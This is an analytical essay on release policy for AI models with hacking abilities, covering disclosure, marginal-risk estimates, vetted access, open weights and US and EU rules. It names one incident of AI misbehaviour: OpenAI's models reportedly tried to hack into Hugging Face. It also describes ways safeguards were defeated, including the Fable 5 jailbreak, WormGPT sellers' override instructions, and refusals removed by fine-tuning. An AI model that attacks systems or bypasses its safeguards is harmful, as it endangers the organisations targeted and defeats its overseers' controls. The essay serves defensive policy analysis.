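Withholding still helps before a patch exists, but researchers now have to withhold more. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw given only a rough idea of what it concerned. A researcher who announces a serious bug in a named program and promises details next month may already have revealed enough for an attacker to find it. Once the patch is public, withholding a finished exploit protects users less than it used to, because an attacker may be able to produce one within days. Withholding still deters people who would run free code but wouldn't spend $1,000 or learn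 to direct an agent to get an exploit.

### Why disclosure fits models poorly

If a model finds a flaw in a browser, the model's user can report it through coordinated disclosure. The model's ability to write exploits is much harder to disclose this way, because the process depends on someone being able to remove the danger before it becomes public.

Suppose the crime-forum lab finds that its generative model writes convincing scam messages in six languages. The lab built the model, so it has no outside developer to notify. If it built on another company's open model, it could notify that company, but the company could not change the lab's copy. Customers of every bank are at risk, and no bank can remove the model's ability. Fang's team had an easier case, because OpenAI ran GPT-4 and could act on the report.

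A company that runs a model on its own servers can do something close to patching it by blocking certain requests or retraining the model, and every user gets the change at once. But a slightly different request may get round the block, and the same request may work on a competitor's model. A disclosure deadline also makes less sense if no patch is possible, because there is no repair to speed up and the deadline only sets the date on which attackers get the details.

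Fixing a model is even harder once people have downloaded its weights. People who don't install a software patch mainly put themselves at risk, so they have a reason to update. An attacker who keeps an old copy of a model puts other people at risk and has good reason not to replace it. Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan, for instance, did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

Some secrets can be cancelled after a model has memorised them. If a lab finds that its model can reproduce a stolen card number, it can tell the bank, which can cancel the card. The number is then useless in every copy of the model. The same method works for passwords, but not for names or medical histories, which a victim cannot cancel.

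### Reporting flaws in AI systems

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a reporting system for flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard form, and developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise legal protection to good-faith testers. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone affected. The system would be most useful when one request defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, since a researcher would not have to find and persuade each company separately. It would help less with the scam-writing model, because passing on a report does not create a fix or change downloaded copies.

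OpenAI's 2026 proposal covers serious flaws in widely used software, but parts of it could be adapted to flaws in models. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the proposal's five stages, which are based on a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, then affected organisations get time to prepare. Responders next involve governments, then warn a wider circle of operators, and publish guidance once the patch is out. Maintainers decide which organisations to tell early based on how much each one protects others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only the details it needs to do its job.

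The PHP case also shows why secrecy has to be brief. The security company Wiz independently found both flaws, and another company had already found one of them with an OpenAI model. Yet the response took about twice the 30 days that Anthropic will normally allow for serious flaws. Neither company has found a disclosure window long enough for every repair but short enough to end before someone else finds the flaw.

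Warning defenders first could work better for a model than for a software flaw. A hint about a flaw may be enough for an attacker to find it, but learning that a lab has a good scam-writing model does not give an attacker the model. The lab could therefore warn many banks and email providers with little danger, and send them sample messages for training their filters. It should be more careful about sharing its training method, which might let a recipient rebuild the model.

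Sharing detection signatures is less reliable. ESET published hashes for seven PromptLock files, which let antivirus products recognise those files. But the prototype had a language model write new code on every run, so a hash of that code would not match the next version. Raz and colleagues instead recommend watching for behaviour that stays the same, such as unusual access to sensitive files or unexpected connections to a language model. A lab could also give defenders varied samples of its model's output to train a detector. The detector would probably get worse once attackers fine-tuned the model, so defenders would need new samples.

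Delaying release gives defenders time, which recent estimates suggest is about five to seven months. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model had similarly strong cyber abilities. In that time, defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a slightly longer gap, using a broader index of hacking skills.

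Delaying a model's release by half a year is useful if defenders can spend that time fixing software. It helps less against scams, because banks can improve their filters but cannot remove their customers' vulnerability to deception. A delay also achieves little if the model is no better than those already public, which is likely for a small university model. The lab should compare its model with current open ones before deciding to wait, and tell banks about any card numbers the model has memorised, whatever the result.

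## Open weights or vetted access for security models

A lab that compares its model with those already public is estimating marginal risk, the harm attackers could do with the release beyond what they could do without it. It then has to weigh that harm against the benefit to defenders.

Anyone can download open weights, and the developer cannot take them back. Under vetted access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, approves each user, monitors for misuse and can revoke access. A developer can also choose not to release the model.

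### A worked example of marginal risk

Suppose a university lab has trained a model that turns descriptions of software flaws into working exploits. The figures below are invented and show the yearly effects of releasing the model, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Kind of release | Harm added by attackers | Harm prevented by defenders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable public model | Open weights | 30 | 12 | −18 |
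| No comparable public model | Vetted access | 1 | 8 | +7 |
| Comparable model already public | Open weights | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Comparable model already public | Vetted access | 0 | 2 | +2 |

If no comparable model is public, criminals who now do $100 million of damage a year would do $130 million with the lab's model. This marginal risk of $30 million exceeds the $12 million of harm that defenders would prevent with the model, so the lab should not publish the weights. Vetted access would help fewer defenders, but it would keep out nearly all the criminals.

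Now suppose another developer has already published a similar model. Criminals already do $128 million of damage without the lab's model, so releasing it adds only $2 million. Defenders also gain less, since they can use the other model. But the lab's version might run on cheaper hardware and reach small organisations. In this case, open release is slightly better than vetted access.

Publishing the second model does more good than harm only because defenders keep more of their gain than attackers do. If the model were worth just $1 million to defenders, publishing it would do more harm than good. A developer who argues that similar models already exist therefore has to explain what its own release would add for defenders.

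Nobody can measure these quantities well, and small errors can change the result. The lab also has more to lose from releasing too readily than from being too cautious, because it can publish weights later but cannot withdraw them. Small risks also add up. Ten developers could each add $2 million of harm, and each could correctly say that its own release had changed little.

### How vetted access works

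With vetted access, the developer reviews applications, and approved users can only send requests to the developer's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI both run vetted access programmes for security work. DarkBERT's developers also review applications, but successful applicants download the model and run it themselves.

An applicant first describes the work it wants to do. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A Korean developers' forum describes the tiers in *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply for it. Penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, need Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. The remaining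 tier is Specialized Access. Users in higher tiers are blocked less often but must prove more about their identity and security.

The developer then checks that the applicant is real. It also has to confirm that the person logging in is the one it approved, since a criminal could steal an account more easily than pass the check. OpenAI requires organisations in Daybreak Red, its highest tier, to use single sign-on and multi-factor login, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). Anthropic gave Defense Access users until 15 December 2026 to adopt a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use an account.

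Developers enforce permitted uses partly through software. Anthropic's public models run with classifiers that block most security work, and approved users get versions that block less. OpenAI went further and trained its latest security model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Developers still can't tell from these controls whether a user has permission to attack a particular server, because a tester who exceeds a contract may send the same requests as one who respects it.

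Developers monitor what approved users do. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its vetted access programme, so that it can review suspicious activity later. Retention has drawbacks for some defenders. A bank may be unwilling to send an outside company a list of its unpatched flaws, and the developer's records become an attractive target for thieves.

The last step is withdrawal, and a dispute in June 2026 showed how far hosting a model makes this possible. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got round the safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case,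 supply an exploit.

The US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later, on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). This classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

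Nobody could have suspended a model with open weights, as the copies of GPT-4chan showed. But the suspension also cut off defenders who relied on Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak had been found in the public model. Defenders who depend on a hosted model can suddenly lose access to it because of someone else's actions.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI was the first large developer to hold back a language model over fears of misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write passable news stories, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. It published a 124-million-parameter version immediately, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let some outside researchers study the larger versions.

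The feared harms had not appeared by November 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that this was partly because alternatives were already available. In August, two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. The engineer Chip Huyen thought at the time that the staged release had achieved little because others could easily copy the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

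GPT-2 is weak evidence for or against staged release. The lack of harm may mean that OpenAI was too cautious, or only that the model's writing was too poor to be worth misusing. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* argues that the original fears of machine-written spam and fake news later proved justified, though by then people were using much better models. A staged release is worthwhile only if the developer can learn something between stages and is willing to stop.

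For the next seven years, most developers tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. Anthropic broke with this practice in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to defensive security work. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

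Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to the machine. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but he expected the caution was justified this time.

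A week later OpenAI gave only a vetted group of vendors and researchers initial access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI also said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and offer the new model to users in the programme's highest tiers.

A model's capabilities are a better guide to how to release it than the source of its training data. A norm that applied only to models trained on hostile text would not have covered Mythos Preview, a general model that had improved at mathematics and ordinary programming as well as at hacking. Conversely, a lab can train on hostile text and get a harmless classifier.

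### What had changed by December 2026

By the end of 2026 both companies were offering a guarded version of their models to the public and a more permissive one to approved users. Anthropic released its newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Three weeks later it offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

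OpenAI had split its own programme into Blue and Red tiers by August, when it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The new model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model with the same tools. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as highly severe. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" under its own safety framework, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives these figures.

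Access narrowed as the models became stronger. At launch, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, so membership of the Daybreak Red tier was not enough to use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes this limit to fears that the model could supercharge cyberattacks. OpenAI plans to extend access to the rest of the tier.

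Anthropic went further at the end of November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes both statements in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

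The pause is separate from the six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, although some reports confused the two. For the delay, Anthropic moved the pretraining of a future model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that the company withdrew none of its existing models.

The release pause matters more for publication norms because Anthropic made release depend on both what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. A developer of open weights could not adopt the same condition, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers. The pause's weakness is that Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it.

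### Security models with open weights

Some security companies have published models for anyone to download. Cisco, for example, released Foundation-Sec-8B in April 2025. Paul Kassianik and colleagues started from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, and continued its pretraining on about five billion tokens of security text. They crawled the public web for this text and filtered out irrelevant pages, duplicates and poor writing. The resulting model matched a Llama model almost nine times larger on some questions about threats and vulnerabilities.

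Trend Micro had released its Primus models and datasets two months earlier. Yao-Ching Yu and colleagues collected a small set of reliable material by hand, including security companies' websites, Wikipedia articles and MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. They then trained a classifier on it to find similar pages in FineWeb, the large web corpus that the RedSage team also used. Further pretraining a Llama model on the combined 2.8 billion tokens raised its total score on several security tests by about 16%.

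Both companies trained mainly on what defenders write about attacks. Neither lists malware samples, stolen databases or crime-forum posts among its main sources, so the models raise few of the privacy problems that the crime-forum lab faces. The filters they describe mostly selected for quality and relevance. Public security writing contains plenty of detail about how exploits work, and some of it would have passed the filters.

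Cisco justified its release by citing the needs of security teams, many of which want to run a model on their own machines, adapt it to their own records and keep those records private. Trend Micro pointed to a shortage of open training data for security research. Both companies explain well what defenders gain but discuss attackers less. Cisco tells users in its documentation not to write malware or phishing messages with its model, but nothing enforces this after a download.

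The best argument for both releases is that they added little to what attackers already had. Anyone with a modest budget could have collected the same public pages and trained the same public Llama model. Both models have eight billion parameters and are far less capable than the models criminals can now download from general developers. But both companies mainly reported how well their models answer security questions, which is poor evidence of whether the models can carry out an attack.

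### Testing a model the way an attacker would use it

OpenAI measured more directly how much attackers could gain from gpt-oss, its open-weights models, before releasing them in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards from a gpt-oss model and then train it to do harm, so they did this themselves, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

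They first removed the model's tendency to refuse. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Finally, they compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with other developers' open models.

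The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" danger level in both subjects. It was at most slightly better than existing open models at the biology tasks and did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

OpenAI's comparison of its model with other open models estimates marginal risk, meaning what criminals would gain from the model's release. The comparison with o3 shows whether the model is dangerous in absolute terms, but o3 is the wrong baseline for marginal risk because criminals could not download it. OpenAI was right to make both comparisons, since a developer who looks only at marginal risk may approve a long series of small increases in risk.

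Malicious fine-tuning can still underestimate what attackers will achieve. Criminals have years to work on downloaded weights and can use training methods that did not exist at the time of release, but OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than most criminals. Outside experts reviewed its methods, but the company tested its own product and made the release decision itself.

A university lab could run a small version of this test in a few days. The lab that trained on crime-forum posts could fine-tune both its generative model and the open model it started from on the same few hundred scam messages, then ask people to judge the results without knowing which model wrote them. If the two did equally well, the forum posts had added little that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. If the lab's model was clearly better, the posts had added marginal risk, and the lab should withhold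 the weights.

### The official tests of Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model before its weights become public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on its servers on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking skills and published their results on 23 July.

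Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for hacking, scored 24%. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

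These tests have clear limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, found the model substantially more reliable at long attacks than earlier open models, but the model produced no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest set.

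Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 matters more for marginal risk than its gap behind the best American models, which the institutes emphasized most. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, whereas anyone could soon run Kimi K3 without restrictions. The release gave attackers a real improvement over GLM-5.2, mainly against small and poorly defended networks.

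TechInformed reports that Moonshot published the weights under its own licence. The institutes had no power to prevent this, but they gave defenders a few days' warning. The stronger GLM 5.3 followed in August, so a developer who had postponed a model like Kimi K3 in July could have argued by September that releasing it would add almost nothing. An estimate of marginal risk therefore needs a date and a list of comparison models.

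### What criminal chatbots are made from

The available evidence suggests that most criminal AI products do not depend on special collections of malware or fraud data, so controlling such collections would probably do little to stop them.

WormGPT, the best-known of these products, went on sale on a hacking forum in 2023. Its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, the same open model that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan, and had trained it on data that included material about malware. He kept the data secret. Daniel Kelley, working with the email security company SlashNext, tested it by asking for a message pressuring an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result very persuasive. A model can write such a message without being trained on material about malware. The seller closed the service within weeks and blamed the publicity.

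Others soon reused the name WormGPT. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products with that name and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. The sellers had mostly added instructions to ignore the models' safety rules, though Cato thought they might also have fine-tuned the models on criminal data.

A broader study, which Zilong Lin and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2024, supports the same conclusion. They collected 212 malicious AI services that criminals offered in 2023 and identified eight underlying models, along with 182 prompts that sellers used to get past the safeguards of commercial ones. The typical seller resold someone else's model, either an open one without safeguards or a hosted one with a jailbreak.

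The evidence comes from products that criminals advertise, and sellers exaggerate. A skilled group that had trained a good model on stolen data would have little reason to offer it to strangers. Still, the evidence suggests that hiding every corpus of scam messages would not have prevented WormGPT, and that a lab would create a particular danger by publishing a finished attack model, because it would give these sellers something they have lacked the skill or patience to train themselves.

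### The strongest case for each kind of release

Open weights give defenders independence from model providers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the main benefits: users can run a model privately and adapt it to their work, and no provider can change it or take it away. Open models are often cheap too. An attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. Attackers get the same prices, but a small charity's only technician may not be able to afford such tests otherwise.

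Hugging Face used open-weights models to help fend off OpenAI's models when they tried to hack into the company in July 2026, The Decoder reports. Someone responding to an attack has to examine hostile code immediately, but a public hosted model may refuse to help, and applying for vetted access takes time.

Researchers also need open weights to repeat each other's work. OpenAI will retire GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview, one of its earlier security models, in February 2027, and after that nobody outside the company will be able to check a result that depended on it. A downloaded model stays the same. Some research, such as studying a model's internal activity, is impossible without the weights.

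The case for vetted access is that developers cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Training a model to refuse does not help much either. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI warns that people who run open models themselves can circumvent the safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts well.

The case for vetted access is strongest when a model is well ahead of any public model and defenders can use the time this gives them. Mythos Preview met both conditions, because software makers could fix many of the flaws it found before an open model had similar skills.

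Some models are better not released at all, even to approved users. A lab might train a model to rewrite ransomware until antivirus products miss it, or to refine scam messages according to which ones made victims pay. Defenders would benefit from seeing what such a model produces, but they can get that from samples and seldom need to run the model themselves. The lab must weigh the small benefit of giving them access against the risk that a dishonest employee or a thief at one approved organisation misuses the model, and against its own exposure under laws that prohibit supplying hacking tools.

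It is hard to decide which models are mainly for attack. Penetration testers and software makers use exploits every day to find out which flaws matter, so a model that writes exploits can serve defense as well as attack. A practical test is whether the model would let defenders do anything substantial that they could not do with samples of its output or vetted access to a general model. If the lab cannot name such a use, it should publish its measurements and withhold the model.

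### Who chooses the defenders

The most serious objection to vetted access is that private companies decide who can defend themselves well. Because they sell these models, they have a commercial interest in favouring large customers, and they could turn away a competitor or a critic without explanation. Andrew O'Shei makes a related complaint in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026). He accepts that restricting OpenAI's latest model is practical, but points out that open-source projects do not have corporate security budgets. Their volunteer maintainers receive the many reports that other people's models generate, but may not have access to those models themselves.

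The companies have partly addressed this objection. Alongside Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and individual researchers can apply for its lowest tier. But price remains an obstacle. OpenAI charges $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Cyber, well above what it charges for its general models.

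Outside checks exist, but they mostly concern whether the models are safe. Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company with access like that of employees. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists this among the company's voluntary measures. An evaluator who tests a model's hacking skills does not learn whether the company unfairly refused an applicant access.

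Governments would not necessarily choose better. When the US government decided in June 2026 which organisations got Mythos 5 back first, it began with American operators of critical infrastructure. That was a reasonable priority for the United States, but it left foreign hospitals waiting. Unfairness among defenders is a good reason to demand published criteria, reasons for refusals and an appeal to someone outside the company, but it does not justify publishing a dangerous model's weights, because that would also give the model to every attacker.

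### How long a head start lasts

Another objection is that vetted access achieves little because open models soon catch up. They do catch up quickly. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump, but GLM 5.3 matched it the following month.

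Even a short delay is useful when defenders can use it to repair software, as they could with Mythos Preview. Delay is less useful for a scam-writing model, because no patch can stop scams.

Open models also catch up because developers choose to publish them. A developer that calls its release harmless because others will soon publish something similar is helping to make that prediction true. The prediction can still be right. If a comparable model is certain to appear next month, waiting prevents only a month of harm, and the benefit to defenders of releasing now may outweigh that harm.

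Developers should therefore treat vetted access as temporary in most cases and say what would end it. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview. It planned from the start to test safeguards on a weaker model before offering similar models widely, and it released Fable 5 to the public about two months later. The jailbreak and the suspension that followed suggest that two months was too short.

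### What US and EU rules require

The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026) does not require developers to do anything before releasing a model. It gives federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and choose those partners with officials. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models.

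The order may also help defenders whom companies overlook, because it requires the cybersecurity agency CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI. This provision targets the attackers, so a lab that published a model would not fall under it merely because someone misused the weights.

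The crime-forum lab could therefore publish its model in the United States without telling the government. But the voluntary framework did not limit the government's other powers, so a developer cannot safely assume that officials will never intervene. Less than two weeks after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline.

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for developers, with two exemptions for research. It does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A lab can therefore train a model on crime-forum posts and attack it on its own machines without meeting the Act's requirements.

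The position is less certain once the lab posts the weights publicly, because it can no longer be sure that research is the sole purpose. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models apply when they put a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A university that publishes a model with a paper may not be doing that, but a company such as Cisco or S2W would find that harder to argue. A lab that only fine-tunes somebody else's model is also unlikely to count as such a developer, because the European Commission's guidelines normally require it to have used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

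Companies that do fall under the Act need not supply the usual technical documentation if they publish a model under a free and open licence, although they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

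Neither the American order nor the AI Act has a special rule for models trained on malware or criminal data. A small model that writes excellent phishing messages would probably not fall under the strictest duties of either, since its developer used little computing power and it can't break into anything by itself. The AI Act's research exemption doesn't extend to data-protection law, so a lab exempt from the Act can still break the GDPR by publishing a model that repeats victims' names and addresses.
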